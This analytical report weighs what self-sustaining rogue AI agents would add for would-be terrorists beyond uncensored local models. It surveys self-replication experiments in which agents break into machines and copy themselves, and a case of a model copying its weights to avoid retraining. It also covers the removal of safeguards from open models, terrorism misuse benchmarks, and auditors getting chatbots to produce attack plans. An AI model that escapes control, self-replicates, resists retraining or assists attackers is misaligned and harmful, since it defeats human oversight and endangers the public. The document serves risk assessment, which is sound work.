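# What persistent rogue AI agents would add for would-be terrorists who already have uncensored local models

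## What is being compared with what

A persistent rogue agent is an AI program that pays for and maintains its own operation and that no person or organisation controls. Nobody has yet reported one in the wild. The usual worry is that nobody could switch such programs off. A more specific worry is that, if many of them were at large, some might seek out people who want to commit mass-casualty terrorist attacks and help them by drawing them into a plot, directing it, paying for it or putting one attacker in touch with another.

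There is no recorded case of a rogue AI agent helping a would-be terrorist. The relevant evidence comes from human handlers, ordinary chatbots and experiments, and none of it applies fully to rogue agents. Even if some rogue agents would help attackers, more attacks would not necessarily succeed, because anyone can already download an AI model that no longer refuses requests and run it in private. Rogue agents therefore matter only for what they would add to such a model.

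### Uplift over the next best thing

Suppose a neighbour offers to drive you to the station, which would get you to your train on time 95 times in 100. If the bus would get you there on time 90 times in 100, the neighbour's help adds five percentage points. On a Sunday with no buses, when you would otherwise have to walk and would be on time only 10 times in 100, the same drive adds 85 points because the alternative is worse.

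Marginal uplift is the increase in attackers' chance of success, or in their number, over what the best alternative already available to them would give. The baseline is the best alternative because a comparison with attackers who have no help at all would make every new tool look formidable.

Policy writers use a related idea, marginal risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes it as the degree to which a new model raises risk beyond what is already within reach, and warns that the comparison needs a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The baseline here also moves, because each time a developer publishes a better model for anyone to download, the attacker's best alternative improves and the uplift from a rogue agent of fixed ability shrinks.

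A little arithmetic separates the two ways in which uplift can arise. If A people attempt attacks and each has a chance p of succeeding, the expected number of successes is A × p. Some new source of help raises the chance to p′ and the number of attackers to A′. The change is then

A(p′ − p) + (A′ − A)p′

where A(p′ − p) is the gain from making existing attackers more effective and (A′ − A)p′ is the gain from adding new ones. With invented figures, ten attackers at 10% give one expected success. Raise the chance to 12% and add two attackers, and the total is 1.44, of which 0.2 comes from effectiveness and 0.24 from recruits. A good technical adviser can work only on effectiveness. A persuasive stranger might work on numbers.

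Either kind of help may achieve very little if attackers are short of something else. The requirement whose shortage limits the number of successful attacks is called the binding constraint.

### Models, agents and weights

A language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of a text, and chatbots work by repeating that step. In an agent, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains, the model also gets a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, then picks a step and uses the result to pick the next one.

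What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very large file of numbers. Some companies keep this file on their own computers and sell access to the model, which is then called a hosted model. Others release an open-weight model, publishing the file so that anyone can download, run and alter it, and they cannot recall it afterwards. According to Zhang, the developer of a hosted model can update its filters, watch for suspicious use, close an account or shut the whole system down, but can do none of these things once the file is published.

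An uncensored local model is an open-weight model that has had its refusals removed and runs on hardware the user controls. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Hosted services have other safeguards as well, but on an open-weight model this training is nearly the only one, and the user is free to alter the file that contains it. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the well-known ways of removing safeguards basically all work.

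### What makes an agent persistent and rogue

Three properties go into the idea of a persistent rogue agent, and they can come apart.

A persistent rogue AI agent keeps running without an owner. It finds its own computing power and pays or steals to keep it, so there is no subscriber to ban and no operator whose arrest would end it. It begins new courses of action that no person asked for. It also exists in many copies, so shutting one down leaves the rest running, and a great many people could talk to it at once.

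Existing software has some of these properties without the others. A computer worm spreads in large numbers after its maker has lost interest, but it follows a fixed script. A commercial chatbot runs in many copies, all controlled by one company. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* recounts how roughly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents took steps that no human had ordered, but they still belonged to a company that could stop them.

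The distinction matters for terrorism because each property would add something different. Initiative might let an agent reach someone who was not looking for help. Freedom from an owner might let it continue after a setback and spend its own money. Having many copies would let it work with several attackers, but only if the copies shared information.

### What an attacker can use today

A would-be attacker is someone who wants to commit a terrorist attack and has begun to consider how. They can get three kinds of AI help without a rogue agent.

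The simplest way for a would-be terrorist to use AI is to put questions to an uncensored local model. No company sees the conversation, and the model does not refuse. But it only responds when prompted, so its usefulness depends on whether the user knows what to ask and keeps asking.

A more demanding option is an attacker-run agent, an uncensored local model that the attacker has set up to plan, remember and use tools on their behalf. Such an agent can do most of what people imagine separates a rogue agent from a chatbot. The software that turns a model into an agent is free and public. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models with ready-made agent programs that they did not tune for the task. An agent program can save notes and read them back the next week, break a goal into steps, and message its owner when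 a step is due, all without being independent of its owner.

The attacker can also use a jailbroken hosted service, a commercial model that the user has manipulated into answering what it should refuse. The advantage is a more capable model. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. But the company can monitor use, tighten its filters and cut the user off, perhaps in the middle of a plot.

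| | Uncensored local model | Attacker-run agent | Jailbroken hosted service | Persistent rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without refusing | Yes | Yes | Unreliably | Assumed here |
| Remembers, plans, reminds | Little | Yes | In part | Yes |
| A company can watch or cut it off | No | No | Yes | Not if it runs its own model |
| Approaches people who have not sought help | No | Only on its owner's orders | No | Possibly |
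| Brings its own money and computing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deals with several unconnected attackers | No | No | Only in separate conversations | Possibly |

An agent run by the attacker can also supply memory, planning and reminders, so these don't set a rogue agent apart. The two also differ little in reliability, because if a freely available model loses track of a long task, it will do so whether it runs on an attacker's computer or on a server it has hijacked. The remaining differences are the rogue agent's initiative, its independent resources, and its contact with many attackers.

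Approaching strangers unprompted is not entirely unique to rogue agents, since an extremist group could set up its own agent to do it. But that requires a group that wants to do this, and its agent would have an owner whose budget limits it and whose arrest may end it. A rogue agent could approach people where no group is active.

These remaining features have rough human counterparts, described here with terms from the study of terrorism. Radicalization is the process of coming to accept or support political violence. Recruitment is narrower and means bringing a person into a particular group, plot or task. An agent that made the first contact might be recruiting someone who was radicalized years earlier. A remote handler directs or encourages an attacker from a distance, usually by encrypted message, and is the nearest human counterpart to an agent that stays with a plot for months. A paid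 proxy carries out an attack or sabotage for money rather than for a cause, and an agent with funds could in principle hire one. The attacker has to decide whether an unknown helper is what it claims to be or might be part of a sting, a police operation in which officers or informants pose as accomplices.

### How real such agents are in late 2026

Researchers who study replication distinguish an AI system's ability to copy itself onto new machines and keep running there from its inclination to try. Nearly all the experiments measure ability.

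Early evaluations of self-replication tested the component abilities separately. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities that a self-sustaining agent would need: getting resources, obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new computers, and staying there for long periods. They concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

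In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research combined several of the pieces in one test. They gave an agent on one machine a single instruction to break into a second machine and set up a working copy of itself there. A run counted as a success when the copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33%. A larger model from the same family succeeded in 9 of 47 such runs, or 19%. Counting refusals as failures lowers the larger model's figure to 7%, but leaving them out is reasonable here because an uncensored version would not refuse.

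In a separate demonstration, the smaller model copied itself along a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the first instruction. The trend was even steeper among hosted models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. Both were installing the Qwen model's weights, because hosted models have no access to their own.

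Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, none of the defences that a real company would run, and login details of a kind that real websites rarely expose. The researchers also told the agent where its target was. Outside the test, the agent would have to find machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" but still thought the research was valuable.

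Rogue agents may not need powerful machines to replicate. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported experiments at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Small models could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger systems completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps from these tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to complete the same simplified sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The resulting population would grow slowly, doubling over days, and there would be no central point at which to stop it.

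Outside experts doubt the demonstration more than the trend it points to. Canal told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms and networks of hijacked devices for two decades, pointed out that the network was emulated and the break-in was trivial. He also disputed the word "self-replicating", saying that Anthropic had split models across devices and that this was "not full propagation" like that of worms, which put a complete copy on each machine they infect.

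There is less evidence about whether agents are inclined to copy themselves than about whether they can. In the Palisade runs, the agents did so because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues cite the UK government's AI Security Institute as having seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models have tried to copy their weights elsewhere under special conditions. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, Claude 3 Opus did so in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Circumstances can therefore bring out the behaviour, but the experiment is weak evidence of how often it would arise unprompted, and no evidence of whether a system that copied itself would then take an interest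 in terrorism.

The nearest thing to a self-sustaining agent outside the laboratory is one that criminals built to hijack other people's AI systems and run on them at the victims' expense. The security company Symantec described it in October 2026, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes its researchers as saying the agent was "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". Human operators set the agent's goal, but its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec captured these instructions with a decoy that did not execute the agent's tools. How many victims the agent had, if any, is unknown. The case is evidence that people are trying to build agents that fund themselves, but not that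 one has lasted.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) separates the year's incidents into AI agents breaking into other people's systems and AI agents breaking out of the confines their developers set. He classifies full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Consistent with this, no public report up to the end of October 2026 describes a self-sustaining population of agents. A small, careful population might go unnoticed, so the absence of reports is weaker evidence against one than it would be against a more conspicuous population.

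The experiments suggest that the systems closest to sustaining themselves are open-weight models, which an attacker can also download. A population of agents running on television boxes would have to use small models, or larger ones split awkwardly across many devices. The first persistent rogue agents would therefore probably offer an attacker no more knowledge than the uncensored model on their own computer, and might offer less. An escaped frontier model could offer more, but it would first have to get its weights out of the company that holds them and then find hardware able to run them.

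### A scenario in which some of them contact terrorists

Ånestrand's blog post *AI 2027* (2025) gives the most explicit picture of rogue agents helping terrorists. It branches off from a better-known scenario of the same name and imagines uncontrolled replication from mid-2026. In the post, the release of a capable open model sets off the first wave, and about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026. Of these, 70% exist to make money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous aims, and 3%, or about 3,000, have destructive goals. The destructive agents attack infrastructure, mostly without success, and make contact with terrorist groups to support them. At that stage they are not sophisticated enough to be of real help with weapons of mass destruction.

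The post is a scenario, and Ånestrand gives no data for its 3% figure. He reasons that defenders hunt the destructive agents hardest, which keeps their share low, while other agents keep becoming destructive, which keeps it above zero. That is coherent, but the same reasoning would also fit 0.3% or 10%. The post cites supporting forecasts of when replication might begin and how many agents there might be, but judging by their titles, none covers what goals the agents would have. The scenario's timetable has not held up well, since no wave of this kind had come to public notice by the autumn of 2026.

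Ånestrand also uses "rogue" more broadly than this report does. Most of the money-making agents in his scenario send their earnings to the people who launched them, and many still follow instructions, but he counts them as rogue because they operate beyond anyone's control. This report's definition requires that an agent maintain itself and that nobody direct it, so fewer of his agents would count, though it is unclear how many fewer.

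The scenario is more useful for showing which AIs give terrorists which kind of help. When terrorists begin developing a biological weapon in 2027, a much stronger leaked model makes this possible, not the 3%. Anyone with enough computing power can run the leaked model, and a terrorist organisation uses a small cluster of copies as attacker-run agents. Ånestrand was not trying to measure marginal uplift, but in his story the dangerous help comes from a model the attackers control, and the rogue agents' distinctive contribution is contacting the terrorists.

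## What uncensored local models already provide

How much a rogue agent adds depends on how much help an attacker can already get from a model on their own computer. The model has to answer dangerous requests, and its answers have to be good enough to make an attack more likely to succeed. Researchers have tested whether well over a hundred models answer such requests, and the uncensored ones answer almost anything. Far fewer experiments have tested whether the answers help.

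### A benchmark for terrorist requests

The broadest tests come from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. On 1 July 2026 it published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a fixed set of requests with a scoring rule for comparing models. The group put almost 2,500 English prompts to 27 models, covering 26 of the 151 kinds of terrorist misuse on its list (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up.

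About a third of the answers gave usable uplift, meaning they went beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway, which the group calls hedged compliance. A simple count of refusals can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Two of the 27 models were open-weight models that other people had stripped of their refusals. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

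The models that still had their safeguards refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons or getting hold of firearms. An attacker may therefore not need an uncensored model for the simplest kinds of attack, because an ordinary chatbot will often answer.

The second edition followed in October 2026 and was much larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the group tested 162 models, ranked 134 of them and used 627 questions. News outlets summarised the same results differently. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) led with the finding that all but two models gave useful information, while CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* said that three in five failed. Of the 134 ranked models, 81 (60%) gave at least one complete answer, and another 51 gave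 useful advice short of that. The other two, both made by Anthropic, provisionally passed.

The October headlines sound worse than those of July, yet the models answered a much smaller share of the requests.

| | Pilot, July 2026 | Second edition, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | 162 tested, 134 ranked |
| Usable answers when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% | Just under 2% |
| Usable answers when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% | 16.9% |
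| Stripped models | 2, complying with 89% and 100% of requests | 13, all of which failed |

The two editions used different models and questions, so the lower percentages do not show that the industry improved in three months. The October headlines were worse partly because a model could fail on a single answer. According to CBS News, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more severe subjects weighted more heavily. If a model gives such an answer to one request in 200, and each request is independent, it has about a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 627 requests. That is a sensible standard for a safety test, since an attacker may need only one answer, but "failed" then covers both models that rarely answer and models that answer everything.

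The stripped models answered nearly everything. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. According to CBS News, stripped versions of popular models appear online less than three days after the original, and one appeared within a day over the summer. The researchers ran that version on a laptop, where it answered requests about a biological toxin and explosives. In late September, Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, held more than 29,000 entries advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

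Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objected to treating all of these models as dangerous, telling CBS News that models without refusals also have legitimate uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's investigators turned to Chinese open-weight models because the leading closed ones misclassified their work as an attack and refused to help. His point is relevant to what governments should do about these models, but it doesn't change what would-be attackers already have, because they can download the same files as investigators.

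### What single questions leave out

Llama's fall from 97 to 3 measures how rarely the stripped model refuses. A small model from 2024 may answer every request, but many of them badly. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges in its report that the scores measure whether a model supplied the requested material, not whether anyone could use it.

The group describes the pilot as a conservative floor and says that the real-world risk is higher. This is convincing as a claim about how often models comply, because a user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or return to it later in the conversation, and the pilot allowed neither. But the answers may help a would-be terrorist less than the compliance rate suggests. People who know how terrorists operate wrote the questions, and a novice may not know which ones to ask. Some answers will contain mistakes that a novice cannot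 spot. A plot also needs people, materials and nerve, so even a perfect answer might not change whether the attack happens.

Tests of whole conversations would come closer to how people use chatbots over weeks. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by dpsorg, describes one that was still in preparation and had no results yet. A simulated user talks with a chatbot, and judges score the full exchange against a rubric that experts helped to write. Testing longer conversations could raise the estimate of harm, because encouragement and small corrections add up, or lower it, because a model may build the rest of a plan on an early mistake.

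The pilot is also limited as evidence about rogue agents because it measured how much more an attacker learns from a chatbot than from a search engine. To measure what a rogue agent adds, researchers would have to give one group an uncensored local model and another group the help of an autonomous agent, then compare how far each got, and nobody has published such an experiment.

### What attackers have done with chatbots

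Real cases avoid some of these problems, since the people in them did want to cause harm. Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had listed more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker covers mass violence and violent extremism as well as terrorism, so some of these attackers were not terrorists in the usual sense.

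The deadliest case that the pilot report describes in any detail is the car bomb that exploded near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, killing at least a dozen people and injuring more than 20. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that the plot was linked to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell whose engineer had used ChatGPT and YouTube for technical research. The National presents cases like this as evidence that the AI industry "has already facilitated deadly attacks", but the facts don't establish that. The cell had someone it regarded as an engineer, and he was also learning from videos. He may have learned something decisive from ChatGPT, or nothing he wouldn't have quickly found elsewhere.

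Other cases have the same gap. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the man behind the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, the only person who died, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. It also describes a 16-year-old who carried out a school attack in Finland in May 2025 after spending months refining a manifesto with a chatbot. In April 2026, Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over accusations that ChatGPT had advised the alleged gunman in a shooting at Florida State University the year before (Bond, 2026, *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT to plan*). The investigation shows only that officials take the accusation seriously.

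To show that a chatbot improved an attack, an investigator would need to identify a step that the attacker failed at, or would have failed at, without it. Counting cases can't show this, because chatbots are now so common that some attackers would have used one even if it gave them no help. The 70 people died in attacks where somebody used AI, but nobody knows how many of them, if any, would have lived if the attacker had used only a search engine.

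These cases are also hard to apply to uncensored local models because the best-known cases involve ordinary hosted services such as ChatGPT. CBS News reports that, apart from one extremist chatbot, the October study found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models. This most likely refers to uncensored models, since the group's own tracker would contradict a claim about all AI models. Uncensored models could be more widely used than the public cases suggest, because a company that runs a chatbot can give its records to the police, while a model on someone's own computer creates no such records.

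According to LBC, a self-identified Nazi took a model whose safeguards had been removed, gave it a persona and sold access to it for $14.88, a price that contains a neo-Nazi code. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and toxins and praised a named terrorist. So at least one extremist has already sold a chatbot that combines unrestricted answers with extremist companionship, with no rogue agent involved. It is not known how many people bought access or whether any of them went on to plan an attack.

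### The Government Accountability Office's test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and programmes for Congress, ran a more realistic test of what a determined user can get from a chatbot. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes how its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks that spring. They used two of the services to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. GAO assigned the scenarios at random, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

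Each of the four services at some point refused, deleted information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques that GAO has not disclosed, and each service produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the suggested locations and interviews with experts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, GAO's Kevin Walsh says a bomb squad commander confirmed that one of the devices would detonate.

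GAO called the plans largely viable, though they contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions an attack date when the targeted event wasn't taking place, inaccurate maps, and physical barriers the chatbot had overlooked. A careful attacker would catch some of these. The investigators were careful, and they drew on professional experience and outside sources to put the plans together, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. The objection is self-interested but fair, since the same chatbot would probably have produced a worse plan for a confused teenager.

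GAO claims that the services assembled viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", even though the information was not new. GAO measured the hours, but it had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so the "weeks or months" were not measured. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic questioned whether the test showed any advantage over internet searches, and GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. Common experience of using chatbots for research makes a time saving very plausible, but it is still unclear how large the saving is and whether it would make an attack more likely to succeed.

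In the test, people with ordinary access and some persistence got what they wanted from four leading hosted commercial products, so attackers do not strictly need to remove a model's safeguards. The companies were also slow to intervene. One suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two removed parts of chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

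Hosted services may have become harder to misuse since then. OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests behind 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, though nobody outside the company has checked this. If hosted services become stricter, uncensored local models will become relatively more attractive.

Walsh also pointed out that the AI cannot go to the store for the attacker. This applies to both uncensored local models and rogue agents. A rogue agent would have to find a person to buy, carry or build anything.

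### Whether the advice works in a novice's hands

Advice should matter most for hard tasks, and the usual example is making a biological weapon. The one controlled experiment here is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

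Unlike the GAO test, the trial had a comparison group, and it measured what people managed to do rather than the answers a model gave them. It found no sign that AI help got more novices through the whole sequence, but too few people finished to rule out a real effect. With 153 people split about evenly, those percentages amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more than half the time.

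Another limitation is that Hong and colleagues used AI models from mid-2025, and the leading systems of late 2026 are considerably stronger. This matters less for uncensored local models, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, on the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier. The best open models of mid-2026 were therefore probably about as capable as those in the trial. The result is reasonable, if thin, evidence about what an open model with its safeguards removed could do for a novice in 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

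The participants also differed from terrorists in ways that made success easier in some respects and harder in others. They had a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain. But they had less reason to persist than someone committed to an attack, and no reason to bring in a friend with the right training.

### Efficiency or transformation

Terrorism researchers disagree about what this kind of evidence shows. Sceptics think AI makes some terrorist work more efficient without transforming what terrorists can do. Attackers could already study a target from their laptops using maps, photographs and official websites, and a chatbot lets them do it faster. There is little evidence that anyone has used a chatbot's answer to develop a working method of attack that was previously unknown. Chatbots also make things up, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on them for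 dangerous work.

Sceptics also point out that terrorists have generally preferred tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to get. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed that it could use them on a serious scale. While governments warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and of devastating cyberattacks, attackers were using knives and vehicles. On this view, predictions that a new technology will transform terrorism have a poor record, and focusing on them takes attention away from more ordinary threats.

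The best reply is to accept nearly all of this and argue that the preference for mundane tools, which sceptics find reassuring, is a reason to expect terrorists to use uncensored local models. If they like tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, they should like a model that costs little or nothing, takes questions in plain language and works without any company watching. The second part of the reply is that a model can help without supplying one decisive secret. It might clear up a misunderstanding one week and talk the attacker out of a doubt the next, and these small contributions could add up to a good deal for someone working alone.

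Hadley, who founded and runs Tech Against Terrorism, goes further. He told CBS News that the loss of control people fear from AI "has already happened", because so many open models are broken and nobody has noticed.

The sceptics claim that AI has not made terrorists much more capable, and the reply shows that terrorists have good reason to use stripped models. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because terrorists can adopt a tool without becoming much more capable. Smartphones and online maps also meet the sceptics' criteria, and attackers use them routinely, yet it is hard to name many attacks that would have failed without them. The reply's argument that small contributions add up does bear on capability, and it is plausible, but the evidence for it is still mostly anecdotal.

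Evidence about why would-be attackers fail would settle the matter. If many fail because they cannot work out what to do next, a patient adviser that never refuses could help some of them succeed. If they fail because they lose the will or the police arrest them, better advice will change little. The benchmarks and the GAO test cannot distinguish these possibilities, since neither followed anyone through a plot.

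Rogue agents seem unlikely to add much as advisers, however useful advice is to terrorists. If advice makes little difference, a rogue agent's advice does too. If a private, obedient adviser is close to ideal, a terrorist who already has one has less reason to want a rogue agent, which would offer similar advice but answer to nobody.

### Why a rogue agent's advice would be much the same

A model's answer depends on its weights, the text it receives and the amount of computing used for the reply. If a rogue agent and an attacker's laptop run the same open-weight model with its refusals removed, the same question will produce the same range of answers on both, with only chance variation between them. Operating without human control does not give the agent any knowledge that the model lacks.

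The rogue agent might still get more out of the model file. It could work on a problem for longer, try several approaches, or search the web for what it lacks. An agent running on the attacker's home computer can do the same, but more slowly. A plot usually lasts weeks or months, so waiting overnight for a better answer is not much of a handicap. The rogue agent would have a real informational advantage if it had learned something from other attackers, because nobody can download that knowledge.

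The larger exception is that some open-weight models are far too big for any home machine, because a computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes up half a byte, so Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four countries in the Palisade experiment, has 27 billion parameters and needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

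A rogue agent could therefore offer an attacker a better model than the one on their laptop if it had taken over suitable servers, but probably not if it were spread across television boxes. An attacker could also get a better model without a rogue agent, by renting servers to run the large model, using an uncensored copy that someone else was hosting, or manipulating a commercial service as the GAO investigators did. Each of these options involves another party who might notice or withdraw access, as does relying on a rogue agent.

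It is uncertain how much better the larger model would be. The Epoch AI figure of six months to a year is the gap between the best open models and the best closed ones. The best open models are usually the largest, so an attacker limited to a home computer will be further behind than that. CBS News reports that some stripped models available for download are "mere months" behind the frontier, but those are probably among the larger ones too.

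For a stabbing or a vehicle attack, the extra ability would hardly matter, since small models already cover what there is to know. It could matter for a task just beyond the models people can run at home. Suppose some weapon becomes feasible for a novice only with advice of a certain quality, and large open models reach that level nine months before home-sized ones do. During those nine months, a rogue agent with data-centre hardware could give attackers advice that their own computers could not. After that, the agent would no longer offer an advantage for that weapon, although larger models might by then have made another one feasible.

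## What it means for one constraint to be binding

Better advice leads to more attacks only if would-be attackers are failing for want of it. Sceptics doubt that they are. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggests asking first why there is so little terrorism. Part of his answer is that "most people don't want to do terrorism". As a series of steps, the sceptics' argument runs:

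1. An attack needs someone willing to carry it out.
2. Such people are rare.
3. Advice does not make anyone willing.
4. Therefore better advice adds little.

The conclusion does not follow even if all the premises are true. Few people try to climb Everest, and better weather forecasts make hardly anyone else want to, but they could still double the number who reach the summit. Similarly, if ten people a year are willing to carry out one attack each, there can be at most ten attacks however good the advice is, but the number that advice could add depends on how far below ten the total is now, and why. The sceptics therefore need a further premise about what stops willing people from succeeding, and whether it supports their conclusion depends on how the requirements for an attack combine.

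### Requirements as a chain

A simple model treats a plot as a series of steps at which people drop out:

completed attacks = people drawn to violence × share who start a plot × share who persist × share who are competent × share who go undetected

Each share is a fraction of the people who got past the previous step. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people are drawn to violence and 1% of them, or 100, start a plot. Half of those persist, 40% of those who persist are competent, and 20% of the competent ones go undetected, so four people complete an attack. The table changes one or two of these figures at a time.

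| Invented case | Start | Persist | Competent | Undetected | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Uncensored local models | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Perfect advice | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Local models, and an agent doubles the number who start | 200 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 |
| The same, but contact with the agent halves the share undetected | 200 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |

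In this example, local models double the number of attacks even though only one in a hundred people drawn to violence ever starts a plot. If ten people started plots instead of 100, local models would still double the number of attacks, but only from 0.4 to 0.8. Having fewer willing people reduces the number of attacks that advice adds, but not the percentage increase.

The effect of advice is also limited because no share can exceed 1, so raising a share from x can multiply the number of attacks by at most 1/x. With competence at 0.4, perfect advice would multiply attacks by 2.5. Once local models have raised competence to 0.8, perfect advice can multiply them by only 1.25, from eight to ten. A rogue agent's advice would therefore add little if attackers already had nearly all the help that advice can give, however many attackers there were. Raising the share who start from 0.01 to 1 would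 multiply attacks a hundredfold, but that share may be so small because it is very hard to raise.

The result also depends on the baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for judging marginal risk. The analyst identifies the threat, describes existing risk and existing defences, gives evidence of what the new technology adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found the analysis incomplete in six.

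The risk that exists without rogue agents includes the risk from open models that people run locally. In the invented example, an analyst who left those models out would attribute up to six extra attacks to an agent's advice, although the models already account for four of them.

The number of past attacks doesn't show whether few people are willing to attack or few of the willing succeed. Four attacks a year could come from ten willing people of whom 40% succeed, or from 400 of whom 1% succeed. Help that made every attempt succeed would raise the total to ten in the first case and 400 in the second. People who agree that bioterrorism has been rare can therefore disagree about how AI would affect it. Manheim stresses how few people want to commit terrorism, but *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity mostly to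 technological limits and argues that many people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar worry about malicious people of average ability, according to Transformer.

### When only the scarcest requirement counts

The sceptics' argument is valid in a weakest-link model, where only the scarcest requirement matters. A workshop with six bicycle frames and 40 wheels can build six bicycles, and buying more wheels will not help. If ten people are willing to attack and there is enough good advice for 50, there will be ten attacks, and better advice will not add any.

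The rarity of willing people explains why advice on building a weapon would add nothing only if willing people are the scarcest requirement and everything else is plentiful. Nearly every willing person would then succeed, which is hard to reconcile with the number of plots that fail. The shortage more plausibly comes later, for instance in people who can avoid the police. Advice on building a weapon would still add nothing in that case, but because of the later shortage rather than the rarity of willing people.

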